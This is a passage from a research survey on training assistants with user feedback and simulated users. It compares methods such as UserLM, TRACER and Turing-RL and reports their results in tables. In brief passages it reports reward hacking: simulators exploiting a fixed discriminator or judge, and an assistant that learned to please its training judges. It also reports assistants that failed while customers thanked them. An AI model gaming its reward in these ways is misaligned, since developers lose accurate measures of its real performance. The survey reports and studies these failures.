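The real complaints provide weaker evidence because nobody knows for certain what the right answer was. The check was whether the revision had addressed the complaint, which favors the model that had read it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. The checker may therefore have been wrong in some of the cases where the judge seemed to prefer an uncorrected answer, which makes the 34% and 54% for real complaints unreliable. The 54.6% for planted errors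 is much more reliable. No one checked the judge's choices against human ones, because annotators found the long answers too hard to compare.

The two teams also used different kinds of feedback. Before its experiment, Don-Yehiya's team had Gemini 3 Flash discard feedback that would not improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question, such as a request for a vegan version after a user had asked for a pasta recipe. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter. Liu and colleagues did not filter their feedback this way, so a large share of their rewrites probably addressed wishes that were not in the original request. A scorer that sees only the original request is right not to reward those rewrites.

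Some of the noise that Liu and colleagues attribute to users probably comes from the program they used to detect feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, only 30% of the messages it classed as complaints were complaints, so many of the rewrites may have responded to a new request instead.

A blind spot in the judge, GPT-4, could explain why their training seemed to bring no gain on WildBench, but it less easily explains a fall of 20 points. Training a model to satisfy wishes that users left out of their requests could cause such a fall. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefits to carry over to training, but they tested only revisions and did not train a model.

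Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They split each follow-up into separate points and check whether every valid answer to the original request would need to satisfy each point. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback derived from WildChat this way, 19% of the points were fixes that any valid answer needs, 43% were refinements that suit only some answers, and 38% gave no usable direction. By this definition, the detail that Maria's party is for a retirement is a refinement, because the original request didn't include the occasion.

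Li and colleagues train the model's default behaviour only on the fixes. A separate add-on uses the request and the draft reply to determine whether a refinement is needed. With Ministral3, a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method won 66.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Training the default behaviour on both fixes and refinements gave 64.6%, and discarding the refinements gave 64.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest refinements are worth keeping as long as the model does not apply them to everyone.

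They also found relevant, specific and actionable feedback in only 50.4% of the real tasks, compared with 97.0% of tasks in a benchmark with simulated users. Experiments with simulated feedback may therefore make learning from users look easier than it is.

### What this means for self-feedback

A capable model can find many of its errors by rereading its reply, and it may not need a user for those. But when a model cannot correct a reply, it is also less likely to recognise a correct version among the alternatives, so its preference pairs are least reliable where it has most to learn. Qwen3-8B failed to choose the corrected answer in about a third of its own difficult pairs. DPO on pairs that mark the wrong answer as better would make the error more likely.

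Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed what happens when such mistakes accumulate. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, attempted 30 shopping tasks a day on WebShop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks were:

| Who decided what to learn from | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
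| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

Without any training, the model scored about 14. Self-feedback worked nearly as well as the ground truth for a week, but then the model lost most of what it had gained, which a short experiment would have missed. In a year-long run in which the model also read the user's reactions, the average score ended at 5.

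Showing the model the user's words did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp had more success using a separate model as a judge. It read only the request and the user's reaction, stayed fixed during training, and ignored reactions that were vague or merely polite. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from one failed attempt for which the user had politely thanked the assistant. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were still correct. Kongsilp attributes this drop to having too few lessons.

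The model in these experiments is very small, the users are simulated, and most of what the model learned on WebShop was simply how to complete a purchase. A larger model might judge itself more accurately, and its performance might decline more slowly.

Users' reactions are also limited by what users can see. In Kongsilp's customer-service tasks, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database, so a polite assistant that had changed nothing in the database looked much like one that had done the job. The separate judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

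## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Language models simulated the customers who thanked Kongsilp's assistant after it had failed. Real customers might have reacted differently, and many of the methods described so far depend on simulated reactions being close enough to real ones.

A user simulator has to make the requests real users make, in the words they would use, typos included, and leave out the details they would leave out. For example, Maria's friend mentions the retirement only after seeing a birthday speech. A simulator that mentions it in the first message leaves the assistant no reason to ask about it. The simulator should also show annoyance and end the conversation at about the points where people would.

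Simulations can easily exaggerate users' annoyance. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant that users had rated negatively. Users complained explicitly in only 11.5% of the cases and tried to get the conversation back on track in 39.7%.

### Why assistants make easy users

Role-playing simulators use assistant models, which are trained to write complete, orderly and agreeable messages. The models still write this way when instructed to behave like a customer.

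Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference in customer service. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The messages from people and from GPT-4o differed as follows:

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
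| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something had not worked, simulators tended to try another approach, such as offering an email address, while people were more likely to accuse the assistant of being ridiculous. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address, order number and date all at once, whereas a customer might write only that she needs help with a return.

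The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When simulating users, most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did. The human participants were also acting out written instructions, so customers with their own money at stake might behave differently from both the participants and the simulators.

Simulators also tend to rate the assistant higher than people do. GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire as the participants about the same conversations, and it rated the assistant higher than they did on how human it seemed, by 55% of the scale. It rated the assistant slightly lower than they did on whether it had completed the task.

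Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, also found simulated users tidier than real ones in ordinary chat. They split each user's goal into separate details and recorded when the user mentioned each one. Real users gave 56% of the details in their first message, while two assistants prompted to act as users, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave 70% to 77%. Real users used a median of 34 words per detail, and prompted assistants used at least 77.

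### When simulated users object

Role-playing simulators are not always too agreeable. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. GPT-6 Luna wrote its own version of the user's next message. An LLM judge then labelled which messages pushed back, by disputing the reply or insisting on the original position. A separate judgement covered whether the assistant's position was correct. The table gives the percentage of messages that pushed back:

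| What the assistant did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user (all cases) | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed the user's position (all cases) | 8.2 | 27.1 |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users object mainly when the assistant contradicts them, and whether the assistant is right matters less. Luna mostly objects when the assistant is wrong, even if the assistant has just agreed with the user Luna is playing. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was mistaken.

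Part of the contrast depends on how the judge classifies messages. After a challenge, Luna often writes "I meant ..." and restates its request. If all such messages counted as pushback, Luna would react to challenges about as strongly as real users do. Luna's tendency to correct facts appears under every definition Huang tried, although the judges of correctness were also language models.

Better prompts have not solved these problems. Showing Luna three real users' messages as examples brought its overall rate of pushback closer to real users' rate, but it still reacted to challenges and endorsements alike. Telling it to use only what the user had shown reduced how often it objected to endorsements of false claims from 56.6% to 41.3%, but it still disputed more than half of the incorrect challenges. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt of a GPT-5-mini simulator to fix the faults they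 had found, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### UserLM: learning to write the user's side

A learned simulator is a model fine-tuned on messages that real users wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech trained two, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat.

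GPT-4o first summarised each conversation as an intent, a general statement of what the user wanted. For Maria's friend, the intent might be "The user wants a speech for a friend's party". The three turns of that conversation yield four training examples. The model being trained learns to write the opening request from the intent alone, and each follow-up from the intent and the conversation so far. In the last example, it learns to produce a special marker that ends the conversation.

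The intent is vague on purpose. Developers need it to direct the simulator to a task, but if it contained every detail, the simulator would just repeat it.

The team first measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real users' messages:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token) ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability the model gives each token in context. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On WildChat conversations from people who were not in the training data, UserLM-8b reached 4.3, compared with 21.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the figures were 7.4 and 36.3. Starting from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant gave better results than starting from an assistant.

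Six further tests compared how the simulators behave. Higher is better except for overlap with the intent:

| Test | People | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 94.0 | 74.4 | 94.6 |
| Word overlap with the intent | 1.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Ending where the real user did (F1) | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Human-written, according to the detector Pangram | 90.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 |
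| Keeping to the user's role | – | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| Keeping to the intent | – | 71.0 | 94.7 |

One test checks whether the simulator stays in the role of the user. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it does not know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, reverted to acting as a helpful assistant and gave an answer in 61% of cases. Another test checks whether the simulator keeps to the user's intent. The assistant suggests talking about something else, and the simulator should decline. Neither test has a human score for comparison, and some real users would probably offer a guess or accept the change of subject.

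The choice of simulator also affects how capable an assistant appears. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on maths and programming tasks, scored 74.6 when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. The paper attributes the drop to more realistic conversations. But UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information needed for the tasks, roughly ten percentage points less than the prompted simulators, and was far more likely to add demands that were not in the task. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

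### UserLM-2.0: staying on task as well

Gul and colleagues tried to correct this weakness in UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on users' messages as before, then used GRPO to reward whole conversations:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies the intent, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys, according to an LLM judge. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation earlier.

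Naturalness comes from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. It is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, a simulated friend of Maria has four details to convey:

| What the simulated friend does | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
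| Puts all four into one polished message, then ends | 1.00 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.20 |
| Gives three in short messages, then leaves | 0.75 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.55 |
| Gives all four in short messages, then ends | 1.00 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.20 |

The simulator learns to exploit a fixed discriminator. In early experiments, it maximised the naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer and much longer messages. The team therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

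To test the result, the team counted a conversation as valid if it met the quality rule, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the details and passed as natural. The figures are percentages:

| Simulator | Details conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B, another learned simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
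| UserLM-2.0 before GRPO | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real conversations | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as any previously released simulator, but it still does poorly on complex tasks. Its conversations were valid 91% of the time when it had one detail to convey, but only 13% of the time when it had seven, compared with 82% for real conversations.

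The naturalness figures understate the trade-off, because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors rates it at least 50% likely to be human. Pangram's average rating rose from 50.7% to 59.2% during GRPO. But by the other two detectors' ratings, the simulator became easier to recognise even as it improved at its task. The rating from a detector trained on conversations from all the simulators fell from 50.7% to 36.1%, and one trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave them 9.4%, compared with 25.3% for the equivalent detector before GRPO.

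### Rewarding a consistent character

Simulated users also drift out of character. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words, and a simulated student who learns best from discussion may happily accept a lecture. An assistant trained with such users would learn to treat people as easier to help than they are.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, defined three measures of consistency, all of which rely on an LLM judge:

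- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the simulator's messages that fit the persona in its prompt.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of messages, from the second onwards, that contradict none of the earlier ones.
- **Question-and-answer consistency** compares answers to questions about the persona, such as whether the patient avoids crowds, with the answers that the conversation so far implies.

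Before training, 82% of Llama-8B-Instruct's messages fit its persona when it played a student, 66% when it played a patient and 62% in open conversation. Its messages in open conversation almost never contradicted one another, so a simulator can be consistent with itself without fitting its persona.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for each message. Training raised this consistency above the original model's by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. It stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The judge's verdicts matched people's about 80% of the time, somewhat more often than people agreed with one another.

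However, a perfectly consistent user may be unrealistic, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of mind. For example, if the persona of Maria's friend includes a love of jokes, the judge may mark her down for asking the assistant to remove them. A simulated patient who never improves, whatever the therapist does, would be no better for training than one who recovers at once.

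### Rewarding messages that could pass as the user's

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B to imitate particular people instead of following a written character. Their method, Turing-RL, gives the simulator some of a person's past messages, a summary of that person's traits and the current conversation. An LLM judge then compares the simulator's message with the one the person really wrote and gives a score s from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the real message is clearly the human one, and 7 means the simulated message seems to be. The reward is

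[ min(s, 5) − 1 ] / 6.

Because of the cap at 5, a simulated user gains nothing by seeming more human than the real one. Early versions without the cap learned to exploit the judge. With it, a score of 4 earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67.

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people for a test in which they saw a person's history and two messages, and chose the one that person had written. The table gives the share of choices in which they picked the simulated message, so 50% means that they could not tell the two apart:

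| Training | Chats with assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Imitation alone was enough to fool people in the chats. The 57% for Turing-RL means participants found its messages more convincing than the real ones, so it may have learned how people expect a user to sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually spotted the real messages more accurately than the participants did, which suggests the human test is rather easy to pass.

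A simulated message can be convincing without resembling what the real user said. One trained version scored only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity of content in the chats. A low score is reasonable if the aim is to simulate a plausible user, since the same person could ask many different things next. It matters more if the follow-up is meant to show what a particular user thought of a reply.

Gul and colleagues found that LLM judges worked poorly as a reward for naturalness. Without a naturalness reward, 42.0% of conversations passed as natural, compared with 14.0% when a judge scored each conversation during training and 24.5% when it compared them with real ones. Turing-RL got better results with a judge, perhaps because the judge scored single messages against a known person's history. But Wang and colleagues tested the results with people and another LLM judge, not with a trained detector,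 which might have identified more of the simulated messages.

### Matching how real conversations develop

A simulated conversation can be unrealistic even when each message is convincing. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies chats between users of a mobile app and businesses such as clinics and car dealers, where a successful chat ends with the user handing over contact details. In the test data, 51.2% of users did so. Prompted simulators given the same user profiles did so in between 5.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 79.7% (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) of conversations.

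TRACER writes three things at each turn: a short rationale, a score for how interested the user is, and the message itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had added rationales and scores to real conversations to provide training examples. After imitation training, the simulator talks with a fixed assistant and earns a reward for valid formatting, for finishing with the same level of interest as the real user, and for following a similar path to get there. The reward for the path is

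exp[ −α × (D + β × |T* − T|) / T ] × η.

D is the difference between the simulated and real interest scores, T* and T are the lengths of the two conversations, and α and β set how strongly differences count. The factor η lowers the reward if interest barely changes.

To calculate D, the method stretches the two sequences so that they line up as closely as possible. For example, if the real user's interest goes 2, 3, 3, 5 and the simulated user's goes 2, 2, 3, 5, the sequences differ by 1 when compared turn by turn. After alignment, D is 0 because both users went through the same stages at slightly different speeds. The alignment also shows where a simulated conversation departs from the real one. Turns that lead away from the real path get less credit if the rollout has a positive advantage and are penalized more if it has a negative one.

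The 7-billion-parameter version gave contact details in 50.5% of conversations, almost exactly the real rate. It also predicted fairly well which users would give them, with an F1 score of 79.6. The best prompted simulator scored 68.2, which is a weak baseline because a simulator that always gave contact details would score about 68.

Simulated users trained only by imitation almost never agreed, and their F1 score was 33.2. Reinforcement learning therefore made the decisive difference, but the reward for the path contributed little to the outcome scores, since F1 fell by only about one point without it. The reward helped somewhat more in matching the rate of agreement among similar users, where removing it raised the average error from 0.166 to 0.187.

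Annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 49.5% of the time when TRACER produced the simulation, 61.8% when a model trained by imitation alone did, and over 98% when prompted models did. The assistant was the same in training and testing, so these figures do not show how TRACER's simulated users would react to a different assistant. In a smaller check, people played customers for seven assistants, and the ranking of the assistants by success rate closely matched the ranking with TRACER's simulated users (a correlation of 0.955).

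### Explaining what was unrealistic

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes a critique as well as giving a score, because a score alone can't show whether the simulator was too polite or gave away too much. In the paper's method, DITTO, the simulator makes an attempt, then tries again with the judge's critique added to the prompt. GRPO then compares all first and second attempts at the same task. It trains on the second attempts as if the simulator had written them without the critique, so that the simulator learns to make the same improvements without a critique.

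DITTO writes a new attempt and scores that, while SDPO only rescores the old text. In a test of social skills, training with SDPO alone made most scores collapse, and DITTO did better than versions that combined SDPO with GRPO.

Sun and colleagues also assembled SOUL, a set of ten tasks with training data. They include reasoning about false beliefs, playing characters from novels and choosing the wrong answer that a pupil with a particular misconception would choose. Two tasks simulate users of an assistant. MirrorBench compares conversations with human ones for vocabulary and realism, and UserLLM uses the tests from *Flipping the Dialogue*. DITTO and the GRPO baseline both started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct:

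| Task | Untrained | GRPO | DITTO | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorBench | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
| UserLLM | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |
| Average of all ten | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 | 0.663 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the tasks with ordinary scores. The written critiques add 0.03 and 0.07 on the two user tasks, gains that are hard to distinguish from chance with 100 test examples per task. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven because UserLLM's training data came from the same three datasets as its tests. DITTO's high score shows that a small model can learn these skills quickly, but its behaviour in a long conversation with a real goal has not been tested.

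### Why the measures disagree

Each way of measuring realism misses faults that another would catch:

| Measure | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Expecting what real users wrote | Losing track in a conversation the simulator has to write itself |
| Indistinguishability | Messages that a person or program takes for human | Leaving out half the task |
| Consistency | Never departing from the persona | An inability to change one's mind |
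| Task fidelity | Conveying every detail | Conveying them all in one tidy message |

Two simulated users might each want a speech for their friend Maria's retirement party. The first writes "need a speech for marias party fri", gets a birthday speech and leaves. The messages look human, but the assistant never learns what went wrong. The second politely asks for a retirement speech, explains the illness and rules out jokes. This user stays in character but provides all the information upfront, so the assistant gets no practice in finding out what is missing.

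UserLM-8b had by far the lowest perplexity in its own tests, but in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks it scored only 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it packed nearly twice as many names and order numbers into each message as people did. It had been trained on open-ended chats, whereas these tasks gave it detailed instructions for playing a customer. The overall score averages six components, and on one of them, reactions when things went wrong, UserLM-8b was closer to people than GPT-4o-mini was (80.0 against 73.7).

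Whether people can tell simulated users from real ones also depends on who is judging. In a small study reported in *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 72% of one simulator's conversations to be human, compared with 75% of the real ones. But they also judged 62% of the conversations from a weakened version to be human, and they hardly agreed with one another. With judges guessing this much, the near-tie is weak evidence that the simulator resembles real users.

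Average scores can also hide differences between groups of users. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), research on retail tasks found that simulators represent some demographic groups and dialects more faithfully than others. An assistant could therefore appear to serve all groups equally well in simulation but serve some groups of real users worse.

### Do stronger models make better simulated users?

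Evidence from 2026 gives developers little reason to expect role-playing simulators to improve simply because the models behind them do. Among the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. OpenAI's more capable models generally resembled people more closely, although GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. In other model families, higher general ability did not reliably go with greater similarity to people.

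The wording of simulated users' messages has improved least. On Wang and colleagues' measure of human-likeness, GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did little better than the untrained Qwen3-8B because they wrote long, cautious messages that read like an assistant's. In Gul and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol passed as natural twice as often as the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but in only one conversation in ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

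The results for reactions are more mixed. Real users react differently to being challenged than to being endorsed, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all reproduced this difference better than GPT-6 Luna did in Huang's study. But they objected far too often. After a challenge, Sonnet 5.5 pushed back in 50% of its messages and Opus 5.5 in 43%, compared with 21% for real users in the same conversations. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at 14%, was closer to the real rate.

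Training a simulator on real users' messages seems to matter more than its size. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with at most a billion parameters imitated customers well, while human raters found conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini very unrealistic. Size can still help after such training. UserLM-8b beat UserLM-1b on all six behavioural tests, but TRACER did about as well with 4 billion parameters as with 7 billion.

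## Does training with simulated users help real people?

A lifelike simulator is useful for training only if the assistant trained with it serves people better, and realism doesn't guarantee that. A stilted simulator might still teach an assistant to ask about the occasion before writing a speech. Suh and colleagues therefore trained the same assistant against different simulators, kept everything else fixed, and had people compare the resulting assistants.

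### One assistant, four simulated users

All four simulators started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three of them were role-playing simulators:

- **Plain:** follows CollabLLM's instructions for playing a user and writes every message, including the opening one.
- **Real openings:** starts from a real user's first message in WildChat and writes only the follow-ups.
- **Varied manners:** also starts from a real message, and behaves differently from one conversation to the next, for example by being impatient, typing carelessly or asking side questions.

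The fourth was a simulator fine-tuned on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and it also started from real opening messages. Every simulator had a short summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant never saw.

The assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, talked with one of these simulators for up to five turns. Two LLM judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, received the user's aim and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. GRPO used the average of the two scores as the reward for the whole conversation. One training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight GPUs.

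### What people preferred

The team recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants at once. For at least five turns, they saw both assistants' replies side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. Ties count as half a win:

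| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing simulator against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Learned simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Learned simulator against plain role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants detected no improvement from training with the role-playing simulator. They often described the resulting assistant as thorough and polished but stiff and full of bullet points. They found the assistant trained with the learned simulator more personal and attentive, though sometimes long-winded.

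The study with people included only the plain role-playing simulator, which differs from the learned one in two ways, because it also invents the opening message. WildBench helps to separate the two. For each of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant writes the final reply, and judges check it against a list of about eleven requirements. Suh and colleagues used three judges that had played no part in the training:

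| Simulator in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing, plain | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, varied manners | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The learned simulator beats the plain one by 7.9 points in requirements met. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of those points, so some of the benefit attributed to the learned follow-ups in the human study probably comes from realistic openings. The other 4.9 points come from the follow-ups, and instructing the role-playing simulator to vary its manner recovered only 1.1 of them.

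The advantage also depends on the task. Compared with the plain simulator, the learned one added 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but made no reliable difference in maths or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's problem-solving ability. If so, the human study tested the kind of task where the choice of simulator matters most, since it covered only writing.

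### Why practice with a predictable user carries over poorly

In reinforcement learning, an environment's transition rule gives the probability of each next state after an action. In a conversation, the state is the history, the action is the assistant's reply, and the user's follow-up produces the next state. The user's behaviour therefore serves as the transition rule, and replacing the simulated user changes which conversations the assistant is trained on.

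Suppose a role-playing simulator always answers a question about the occasion for Maria's speech in one complete, polite sentence. The policy can learn to ask one question and then write. A real user might answer "its a work thing", ignore the question, or paste in a page of anecdotes. The policy was trained on few such messages, so its next reply may be clumsy and lead the user to send something even less like the training messages.

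In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call simulator collapse. A language model playing the user keeps returning to its most typical behaviour, so the policy trained with it learns narrow strategies that exploit that behaviour. They report that such policies transfer poorly to simulators not used in training and to real users.

Suh and colleagues looked for this effect by testing each assistant with every simulator. They added a second learned simulator that no assistant had met in training, fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a later period with other ChatGPT models. The columns show how each assistant was trained, and the scores are out of 100:

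| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Plain | Real openings | Varied manners | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, plain | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, varied manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

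Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. The two assistants that score 88.5 and 88.7 with the plain simulator differ by 9.8 points with the second learned simulator. A developer who tested only with the plain simulator would conclude that the training simulator hardly mattered.

The gap between the assistant trained with the learned simulator and the one trained by role-play with real openings also widened over a conversation, but only when the learned simulator played the test user. Both assistants then did worse in later turns, and the one trained by role-play declined faster, as one would expect if unfamiliar follow-ups make the rest of the conversation even less familiar. When a role-playing simulator was the test user, the gap stayed about the same from turn to turn.

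Overfitting to the simulator may not fully explain why people saw no improvement from training with the plain simulator. When the learned simulator played the test user, that training still raised the score by 12.0 points, more than half of the 21.6 points gained by training with the learned simulator. But the scores in this table come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward. On WildBench, with other judges, training with the plain simulator produced only about a quarter of the gain from training with the learned one. WildBench is also a different kind of test, but the contrast suggests that the assistant had partly learned to produce responses that its two training judges score highly.

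### Do larger simulators train better assistants?

Suh and colleagues repeated the training with simulators of different sizes. The assistant was always the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Simulator | Underlying model | Requirements met on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, varied manners | Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% |
| Role-playing, varied manners | Qwen3-14B | 57.5% |
| Role-playing, varied manners | Qwen3-32B | 59.2% |
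| Learned | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% |
| Learned | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8% |

The paper concludes that larger models make better learned simulators but not better role-playing ones. Its explanation is that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluently but not more like a real user, while a larger model trained on real messages imitates them more accurately.

The contrast is less sharp than that conclusion implies. The learned simulator did not reliably improve between 7 and 14 billion parameters, only at 32 billion. Among the role-playing simulators, the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons, just outside the 2.7-point margin of error. Size may help role-playing simulators a little, but even the smallest learned simulator scored higher than the largest role-playing one.

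### Why did CollabLLM's users see a benefit?

CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing simulator too, yet more of its users gave their documents top marks, and they finished sooner. The plain simulator in the newer study used nearly the same instructions, and the participants had the same three kinds of writing task. The wording of the role-play prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the different results, but much else differed:

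| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini, with a goal such as a finished article | Qwen2.5-14B, with a short summary of the aim |
| Reward | Task success and interactivity, minus a penalty for length | Helpfulness |
| What the reward applies to | Each reply, judged by its simulated futures | The whole conversation |
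| Training tasks | Documents, programming and maths | WildChat requests of all kinds |
| Baselines in the human study | The original model and a version prompted to be proactive | The untrained assistant and the other trained one |
| Human test | One assistant per person, with ratings and timing | Two assistants side by side, with a choice at every turn |

The assistant's size could matter. Suh and colleagues repeated the WildBench experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same ranking of simulators, but they didn't test a model as large as CollabLLM's.

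The reward is another plausible explanation. CollabLLM's reward favours short conversations and useful questions, and its users saved time. The newer study rewarded only helpfulness, so training was less likely to teach the assistant either habit. CollabLLM's experiments found that different rewards led to different results with the same simulator. Because the newer study varied the simulator and kept the reward fixed, neither study shows how a learned simulator would perform with CollabLLM's reward.

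The two human tests also measure different things. In a side-by-side choice, participants may prefer a finished draft to a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better draft two turns later. The conversation then continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so each assistant often had to build on the other's work, which weakens any advantage that takes several turns to appear. CollabLLM's participants stayed with one assistant to the end, so the study could detect such an advantage.

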